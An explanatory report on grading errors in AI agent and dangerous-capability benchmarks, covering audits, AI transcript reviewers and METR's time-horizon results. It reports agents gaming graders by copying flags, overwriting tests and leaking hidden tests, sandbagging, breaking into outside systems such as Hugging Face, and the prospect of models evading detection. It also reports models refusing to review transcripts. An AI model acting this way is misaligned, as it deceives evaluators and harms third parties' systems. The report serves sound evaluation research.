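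Cybench scores are now high enough for false passes to matter. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated" without auditing the transcripts. When Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same model under the stricter rule, it passed 18 of the 23 challenges, 17 of them cleanly.

Other sets of published challenges have the same weakness. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that one agent's score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it had web search. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and eight by using a published solution. One agent installed a benchmark software package that contained every flag.

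### Flags without a visible attack

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a valid solution because they can't see an attack in the transcript. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced 1,056 flags that six models had recovered on Cybench and three similar benchmarks. They looked for an action that exploited the target before the flag appeared, and found one for 62% of the flags on Cybench and up to 87% on the other benchmarks.

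Some of the remaining flags were deserved. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a tool's output. Human experts reviewed all 127 and judged that the model had worked out the flag in 115, remembered it in nine and guessed it in one. One flag had leaked from the test materials, and one case stayed unclear. Working out a flag can be a proper solution, for instance when the challenge is to break a code.

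Requiring a visible exploit lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. If these percentages are shares of each model's flags, the model had worked out roughly half of the rejected flags itself, so the stricter score contains many false fails.

Milner and colleagues also tested a simpler method, searching the command that produced the flag for suspicious keywords. It marked 28.2% of the recoveries with a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of an honest analysis or just reveal an exposed flag, depending on what the agent did before.

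### Does an unintended route show ability?

When an agent takes down a CVE-Bench server without using the intended flaw, it doesn't show the skill the test is meant to measure, but someone who wants to know whether a model could disrupt a website still has some reason to count the run. That reason is fairly weak for the overload in CAISI's example, because a crude attack on a test server is little evidence that the model could disrupt a well-defended site. It is also no evidence that the model can find and exploit a subtle flaw, which is what CVE-Bench is for.

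The agents that directly contacted the forbidden server showed even less ability, because they had not affected the web application at all. A fail is the right grade for them whether the goal is to measure one particular skill or harmful ability in general.

CyberGym, a newer benchmark with 1,507 tasks, gives a much stronger example of agents showing ability by another route. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the input on the vulnerable program and on a repaired version. The run passes if only the vulnerable version crashes.

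In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) reviewed a complete run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). They concluded that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw from the one described in the task, and that the evidence for another ten was insufficient. Without these 99, the score is 78.8%. In one task, the described flaw was in one part of a font-processing library, but the agent's input crashed another part. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix the flaw behind that crash too.

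An agent that finds and triggers a different real flaw has arguably shown the more worrying skill, because nobody told it where that flaw was. But Ding and Wu found 110 tasks whose descriptions pointed to the wrong flaw. Of the 70 passes on those tasks, 28 triggered a flaw other than the one the benchmark intended, and those agents may have just followed the description.

If triggering the intended flaw is the standard, Ding and Wu's counts can also be used to estimate the grader's error rates. Excluding unclear cases, the agent failed to trigger the flaw in 285 tasks, and the grader passed 89 of them, a false pass rate of about 31%. The score is only 6.6 points too high because the agent succeeded so often. The grader also rejected 20 inputs that did trigger the intended flaw, because they also crashed the repaired program.

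These estimates depend heavily on a language model, which judged the cause of most crashes that didn't closely match the reference crash. Nobody has independently checked its verdicts. The results also come from a single run of one model.

Sometimes the shortcut requires more hacking ability than the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. In July 2026, according to BTW Media, models that OpenAI was testing reached a production database at the AI company Hugging Face while searching for evaluation solutions. If a grader records such a run only as a failure due to cheating, it leaves out the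 most important evidence of the model's hacking ability.

Such attempts are common, although most are less dramatic. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least sometimes. The Decoder reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Whether to allow internet access is a related problem, because real attackers can also look things up. CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure what a model can do, and Kouremetis and colleagues did not count research into general techniques as cheating. A model that reads about a method and applies it to a new target has shown a usable skill. Copying a competition flag from a walkthrough doesn't show that skill, because no real target has its secret published in one.

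Some newer tests avoid the question by having no intended route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, which requires the model to find and exploit flaws in current, real systems. There are no planted flaws or published solutions to look up, and any working route is acceptable. The grader still has to check that the attack had its effect, and the first version of CVE-Bench got that check wrong.

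### Checkpoint credit in DeepRed

Checking only whether an agent captured the flag doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, April 2026) introduced DeepRed, which gives partial credit on ten hacking challenges. The agent controls one virtual machine and has to gain full control of another. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into milestones, such as identifying a service, recovering a password, gaining initial access and obtaining administrator rights. The score is the share of milestones the agent reached.

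One language model summarises the log of the run, and a second uses the summary to decide which milestones the agent reached. To test this, four people labelled 60 runs, with two people on each. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

The automatic labels were less consistent. With the best pair of models, Cohen's kappa against the human labels averaged 0.72, close to the 0.78 between people. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative for all four judges, meaning agreement was worse than chance. The same judges did much better with other summaries, so Grok's had probably lost or distorted the evidence. Kappa, like other agreement figures, doesn't measure how often the judge credited milestones that the agent had missed.

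The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the milestones on average, and the others reached between 5% and 22%. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten challenges. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Many of the early milestones involved only exploring the target.

The milestones still distinguish between models that would all have scored close to zero on flags alone. But these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $10 per million output tokens.

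DeepRed could also give too little credit to an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way, since the benchmark's milestones follow the published solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the runs they labelled by hand, and they say that each of their challenges has only one solution path. For challenges with several paths, they recommend a separate set of milestones for each.

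## Audits across many benchmarks

Several research groups have applied a single audit method to many benchmarks, because an audit of one benchmark can measure how wrong its scores are but not how common such errors are elsewhere.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues began their checklist study, published in July 2025, by collecting 17 agent benchmarks that major AI companies had used to present new models since January 2024 or that had won awards at academic conferences. They based the checklist on good practice in these benchmarks, known failures, their own experience and advice from fields such as software testing.

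The checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Which outcome items apply depends on the grader. For text matching, one item is whether the grader can handle an answer that contains "not". For tests that run a program on random inputs, another is whether the inputs affect the output. For example, the function relu turns every negative number into zero, so a test with only negative inputs would pass a program that always returns zero.

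Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. They also ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven benchmarks failed outcome validity, seven failed task validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting. At least eight had published no score for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The detailed results show that a benchmark "failed" if it missed a single item, so some failures are much more serious than others. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, failed on task validity because its instructions didn't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, failed because an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without knowing the password.

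| Benchmark | Outcome validity items met | Task validity items met | Largest overstatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 100 points |
| τ-bench | 4 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 40 points |
| WebArena | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5.2 points |
| MLE-bench | 1 of 1 | 9 of 10 | none reported |
| Cybench | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | none reported |

The number of items a benchmark meets is a poor guide to the size of its error. SWE-Lancer met twice as many task validity items as WebArena, but one of the two it missed made every score untrustworthy. τ-bench met all ten items, but Zhu and colleagues use its do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity.

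Cybench, whose lead developer co-wrote the checklist, met every item on both lists. It passed the item on keeping answers away from the agent because of the container that held them, but later reviews found agents looking up Cybench flags on the web.

The study also measured grading errors that made scores too high on KernelBench and too low on OSWorld. KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast, correct programs for graphics chips. The grader runs each program on random data and compares the output with a reference program's output. It changes the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so a program can pass and still fail on data arranged differently.

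Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier project, the AI CUDA Engineer, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. How many of these passes were false depends on what the task required, because a program that works for only one shape of data can still be useful.

On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked, because the grader looked for particular elements on live web pages that had since changed. Zhu and colleagues report that this understated the score of UI-TARS, a desktop agent, by 28 points. But the broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the understatement can be that large only if the agent would have completed all 13.

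### Auto Benchmark Audit

Experts have to apply a checklist, which limits how many tasks they can cover. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, gathers each task's instructions, tests and reference answer in a standard format. Claude Opus 4.7 then looks for problems in the instructions, the environment and the grading, and cites the file that supports each finding.

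The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including 23 for agents and tool use. It reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of the agent and tool-use tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), where benchmarks often depend on rubrics and LLM judges.

To validate the tool, the researchers compared its findings with faults others had found independently. For Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they used repairs that the maintainers had proposed without seeing the audit. For two science benchmarks, they used lists of faults from BenchGuard, another auditing project.

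| Benchmark | Known faults | Known faults that the tool found | Tool's findings that matched a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| BixBench | 24 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% | 40.7% |

The last column understates the tool's accuracy, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. When the researchers checked 11 further findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, eight were fully correct and one was partly correct.

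However, the tool had a harder job in the large survey than in the Terminal-Bench comparison, because it had only the task files and not the recorded runs that help it find faults. The survey also used a newer version of Claude Opus. The 25.7% is therefore best treated as the share of tasks that need a closer look.

It is also a poor measure of leniency. Wang and colleagues define a major problem as one that makes a task unsolvable. Taken literally, this definition excludes lenient grading, because a task is still solvable when its test accepts wrong answers. The tool does look for lenient grading, however. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if most of the flagged tasks had tests that rejected good work, but they would also rise if the removed tasks were just hard.

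### When a flaw inflates a score

A flaw can exist without any agent using it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July, separate three questions about a run:

- **Exposure:** did the benchmark make a shortcut available, such as a hidden answer file or a grader that the agent could edit?
- **Engagement:** did the agent ignore the shortcut, come across it passively, use it actively or do further work to exploit it?
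- **Mislead:** did the grader give credit for the result, so that the score overstates the ability being tested?

An agent can engage with an exposure without inflating its score, for example by reading a hidden file but not using it, or by copying exposed answers that earn no credit. A grader that gives credit for an empty submission produces a misleading score even if the agent never tried to cheat. In one case where all three conditions held, an agent asked to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers submitted a published design already known to be optimal. It received full marks, with no sign that it had searched for a design itself.

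By this standard, the SWE-Lancer finding demonstrates exposure, because Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests but not that any agent on the leaderboard had done so. BenchJack, a tool that analyses a benchmark's grading code and builds exploits for it, also doesn't show that agents with published scores used such exploits. The KernelBench result is stronger evidence of inflation because it concerns programs that an AI system wrote and the grader passed.

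Counting attempts to cheat doesn't show how many succeeded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.6 on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. Anthropic documented 18 attempts to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded.

Shao and colleagues had a language model look for all three conditions in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, and checked the model's citations against the records. They report exposure and grader gaming in 67.0% of the runs on FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI, and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, it raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00.

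Those gains apply to individual comparisons. How much they raised a benchmark's average also depends on how often agents used the shortcut. If 5% of runs gained 0.45 each on a scale from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only about 0.02.

### Re-checking recorded passes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October, tested whether passes that a benchmark had already recorded would stand up to four checks:

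1. They rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output to see whether it gives the same verdict.
2. They trace the values in the answer to find out whether the agent computed them, read them, typed them by hand or produced them without any visible source.
3. They compare the agent's claim of success with the result of the regrading.
4. They run the agent on the task five times to see whether the result stays in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

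They applied the checks to 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and 66 from Terminal-Bench. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam cleared all four checks, compared with 42.2% of the 180 on Terminal-Bench.

The other passes were not necessarily false. An agent that truly completes a task nine times in ten has only a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so the fourth check often rejects genuine successes. Instability was the main reason for rejections on Terminal-Bench. The first check also rejects any pass whose grader the researchers couldn't rerun.

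Some of the other findings are better evidence of false passes. When the researchers reran Agents' Last Exam's own grader, it gave zero to some runs recorded as passes. Every model also had passes in which the answer couldn't be traced to any computation. The tracing can also miss false passes, because an invented number looks computed if the agent writes it out with a script.

### The sampling problem

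Several of the single-benchmark audits examined only one kind of verdict, either passes or failures. Reviewing passed runs can reveal only grading that is too lenient, while starting from failures, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, reveals mostly grading that is too strict.

Audits also calculate percentages from different sets of runs. MIRI reports that Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. This figure can't be directly compared with CAISI's figures for cheating, which are shares of all runs.

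To measure both kinds of error, an auditor needs a random sample of the passed runs and another of the failed runs. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 runs and a reported score of 60%:

| | Passed by the grader | Failed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 600 | 400 |
| Runs checked | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts in the sample | 15 | 10 |
| Estimated wrong verdicts among all runs | 90 | 40 |

The estimated number of true successes is 510 + 40 = 550, so the true success rate is about 55%. The grader's false pass rate is 90/450, or 20%, and its true pass rate is 510/550, or 93%. An auditor who checked only the passes would have estimated the success rate at 51%, and one who checked only the failures would have estimated it at 64%.

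Even this sample has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, which is as large as the error in the score. A benchmark with a smaller error would need more checks. The sample should also include weak and strong agents, because a grader's error rates can differ between them. Reviewers shouldn't know the grader's verdict before giving their own. AgentRewardBench comes fairly close to this design, since its experts labelled both successful and failed runs by several agents.

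### How accurate are AI reviewers?

Language models that search transcripts for suspicious runs, like those in CAISI's review tool, also make errors. A model's catch rate is the share of runs with grader gaming that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest runs that it flags.

METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, partly to measure these rates. People had reviewed 2,690 of them, including 103 in which an agent gamed the grader or ignored the task's constraints without being prompted to. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best AI reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs, which included sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) as well as grader gaming.

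METR found the cases of grader gaming by looking for unusual scores and suspicious words, among other methods, so subtle cases are probably underrepresented. This would make the reviewers look better than they are. METR also warns that the share of bad runs in MALT doesn't show how common they are in practice.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with some of METR's models and newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the grader gaming and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts. According to OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught about 98% of the grader gaming, but there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000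 real catches.

A reviewer that catches almost all grader gaming can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags, because honest runs are usually far more common. With a 98% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 3.3% of runs would have to contain grader gaming to produce the ratio that OpenTools gives. If only 1% did, five in six flags would be false alarms.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the reviewers they tested are unsuitable when it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. These estimates rely on the correction for an imperfect grader, so they work well only if the error rates from the labelled transcripts also apply to the new ones.

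This works well only if the error rates from the labelled transcripts also apply to the new ones. Suppose 2% of runs contain grader gaming and the reviewer's false alarm rate is 7% instead of the assumed 5%. The reviewer will flag 8.8% of the runs, and the corrected estimate will be 4.1%, about twice the true figure.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly small or inexpensive models at detecting cheating in 5,021 examples from six collections, including MALT. False alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. On the two collections of long, tool-using runs, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the others, and their catch rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. These two collections also contain different tasks and kinds of cheating, so run length and tool use may not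 be the only causes.

AI reviewers can also be misled by what they read. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. WebVoyager's judge similarly accepted agents' false claims of success.

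## How dangerous-capability tests are graded now

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do or enable serious harm, and its results inform decisions about release and safeguards. Among other abilities, evaluators look for the ability to automate AI research, because a model with it might speed up the development of still more powerful models. METR, which compared SWE-bench's unit tests with maintainers' reviews, tests some OpenAI and Anthropic models for this ability. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, combines about a thousand graded runs into a single figure in hours.

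### From graded runs to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. METR runs the model six times on each task.

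Each run enters the calculation as a success or a failure. Partial progress on a long task therefore earns nothing, and a task scored on a scale needs a cut-off. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. A curve of this kind gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

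A lenient grader has a larger effect on *h* than on an ordinary percentage. Suppose it passes every good run and also a fixed share of the failed ones, the false pass rate (FPR). The pass rate then drops to 50% at a length of

*h*/(1 − 2·FPR)^(1/*b*)

With *b* = 1 and an FPR of 20%, a true horizon of 10 hours is measured as 16.7 hours. If success falls off more slowly, with *b* = 0.5, it is measured as 27.8 hours. At an FPR of 50%, the pass rate never drops below half, so the measured horizon has no upper limit. METR's fitted curve would give somewhat different figures, and a real grader's errors would vary from task to task, but the measured horizon would still be too long.

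METR adds human review to its automatic grading. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may have gamed the grader, then several people review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. Undeserved passes that aren't flagged stay in the data. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and sometimes repairs broken tasks and restarts runs. METR's description of this process gives no error rates for the automatic graders or the review.

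METR also fixes tasks between versions. When it moved to a larger set in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks with confusing wording, scoring errors or easy ways to game the grader. The horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so these changes don't measure how wrong the old grading was. Because estimates can change this much between versions, a horizon needs a version number, as a τ²-bench score does.

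### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test. They differ only in how METR counted the runs in which it caught the model cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
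| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It adds that the rate can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model's own tendencies.

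The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Other choices in the method change the estimate far less. In March 2026, METR found that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that leaving out the public tasks would lower Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

The result is so sensitive because few tasks are long enough to test a model like this. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on this set. A model also tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. For instance, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours every time and failed another third every time. If a model finds a way to game one of the five longest tasks, it could easily do so in all six runs, which would change a fifth of the evidence at that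 length.

Each way of counting runs with cheating also depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. The standard rule treats the model as unable to solve any task on which it cheated, while counting those runs as successes treats it as able to solve every such task. The standard rule's assumption was wrong for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved many more Cybench challenges honestly once it was told not to cheat. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

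METR does not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. Reporting all three is still much more useful than reporting only 11.3 hours, because readers can see that the data don't rule out a far more capable model.

The standard rule also depends on detecting the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would count as success, so the model's time horizon could rise while its recorded cheating rate fell.

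### Longer tasks and human graders

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update also includes work that a program can't easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. They judged none of the designs useful.

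Human graders close some of the loopholes in automatic tests, but they can be too strict. In METR's earlier study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A score of zero for AI-designed evaluations is therefore easiest to interpret if the same researchers also score human designs without knowing who wrote them.

In another of the new tests, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is somewhat relevant to LLM judges, which have to make similar assessments when a rubric covers the quality of reasoning and there is no fixed answer to compare against.

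### How the results entered decisions

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. The three horizons for Sol had little influence on this conclusion because METR didn't trust them. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

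METR's report doesn't describe how OpenAI graded those other benchmarks or give a time horizon that would have counted as Critical. The decision was an overall judgement with no pass mark, so one faulty grader was less likely to change the conclusion. The lack of a pass mark also makes it hard for an outsider to work out how much grading error would have changed it.

METR had relied more on the time horizon when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It called the estimate on trend and the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Doubling or halving the estimate would have left it within that range, so a moderate grading error would probably not have changed the conclusion. For Sol, the choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate by much more than a factor of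 two.

Anthropic includes METR's findings in its system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated.

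METR used this evidence to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR says it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. As with Sol, the test scores informed a judgement, and no fixed score would trigger a safeguard.

METR based its finding for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a narrower set of tests. In the November system card, it concluded that the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Its main evidence was the speedrun task and Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

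A speedrun is easier to grade than most work because an evaluator can rerun the submitted code and time it. A model might still find a loophole in the competition's rules, but the larger uncertainty is how much one such task shows about a model's overall research ability. Even perfect grading wouldn't show whether the model can choose a good research question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

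Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more internal information than the system card did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Newsroom America reports the finding that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.

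Developers also review what METR publishes before a launch. METR drafted its text for the two system cards, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

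### CAISI's new rules

CAISI changed its tests after reviewing transcripts and finding undeserved passes on CVE-Bench and Cybench. It now runs coding tests completely offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites. A total ban would have blocked legitimate research as well as the copying of solutions, since some agents had used the internet to read software documentation or look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography challenges.

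The old CVE-Bench instructions forbade agents to look up any additional details of the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it realistic to download and study the target program's source code. The new instructions allow agents to do so, but still forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. They now also require agents to use the flaw that the task describes. If an agent crashes the server with a generic attack, the run ends and counts as a failure.

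Stating a rule doesn't ensure that the grader applies it. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators could find the affected runs in the transcripts and discard them. If they are common, an LLM judge could check every run and automatically mark violations as failures. The choice between discarding and failing runs can change the result greatly. METR's result for Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and 71 hours when they were discarded.

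Such a judge adds its own errors to those of the original grader. When developing its review tool, CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then examined the flagged runs and refined the instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution for each task made them more reliable, and the clearer rules for agents also reduced false alarms. CAISI does not estimate how many cases the tool still misses.

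CAISI also recommends sharing transcripts, or at least the test settings and review methods. It had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and it learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they did not. It could not have learned this from the scores alone.

### Searching for runs that failed for the wrong reason

The UK AI Security Institute has looked for errors that make a model seem less capable than it is. In one review of its automated safety tests, it analysed 6,390 transcripts and found quality problems that included refusals and faults with the agent's tools. A model that refuses to write an attack fails the task even if it could have written one. A missing tool can also make a capable model fail.

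CAISI, the UK institute and other evaluators later published a joint method for building programs, called scanners, that search transcripts for such problems. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a process that runs from preparing the logs to testing and revising a scanner. The paper itself, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), includes three scanners as starting points:

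- One uses a language model to find refusals, and can separate an agent that refused completely from one that refused at first and then continued.
- Another looks for signs that the model suspected a test.
- The last searches the output of the agent's tools for "command not found" errors, which could show that the environment lacked a standard hacking program.

These checks matter more when a low score would count as evidence of safety. If an agent fails eight of ten runs, four of them because it refused, it scores 20% but succeeded in a third of the runs it attempted. Either figure could differ from its real success rate, because it may have refused the tasks it was best at or the ones it would have failed.

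### What the guidance asks of a grader

The most specific official advice on graders comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample of outputs, check the grader for bias, and consider using several judges or rubrics. The same advice applies to language models that search transcripts for cheating. Evaluators should keep the judge's logs as well as the agent's, so that someone else can examine a disputed verdict.

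The guidance sets no minimum level of agreement and no maximum false positive rate. A representative sample may also be a poor test of a grader when success is rare, as it often is for dangerous abilities. If a model truly succeeds in 2% of runs, a random sample of 200 will contain about four successes, too few to measure what share of successes the grader misses. A grader that marked every run as a failure would agree with people 98% of the time but miss every success.

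The network recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". In a dangerous-capability test, this is a sensible way to find abilities that a strict grader or a faulty tool has hidden. It does little to find false passes that look ordinary, though the guidance also suggests using language models to search for cheating.

Agent tests are outside the document's scope, although the network says that many of its practices apply to them. For advice on agents, it refers evaluators to several other works, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues and AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. NIST published the guide as a draft for comment in January 2026, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary.

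The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result reflects the ability under test and not a flaw in the test. A grader undermines internal validity if it passes failed runs or fails successful ones. An LLM judge that gives the same run different verdicts on different days would make the results harder to reproduce.

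## How strict a dangerous-capability grader should be

A lenient grader can report a dangerous capability that the model doesn't have, which may delay a harmless model or lead developers to add needless safeguards. A strict grader can miss a real one, and developers may then release a harmful model without the safeguards it needs.

### Two graders and one alarm

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a test of a harmful skill. A lenient grader scores one model and a strict grader scores another.

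| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Reported score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 40% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 54% | False alarm |
| Strict grader | 60% | 0.75 | 0.02 | 46% | Missed danger |

The developer restricts the weaker model and releases the stronger one. If the developer knows the error rates, it can fix both results with the usual correction, which gives (0.542 − 0.25)/0.73 = 40% for the weaker model and (0.458 − 0.02)/0.73 = 60% for the stronger one.

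Moving the alarm threshold works equally well. A model that truly succeeds half the time would score 61.5% with the lenient grader and 38.5% with the strict one, so thresholds at those scores would sort both models correctly. When the error rates are known, strictness therefore matters much less than how well the grader separates good runs from bad. The two graders here separate them equally well, since TPR − FPR is 0.73 for both.

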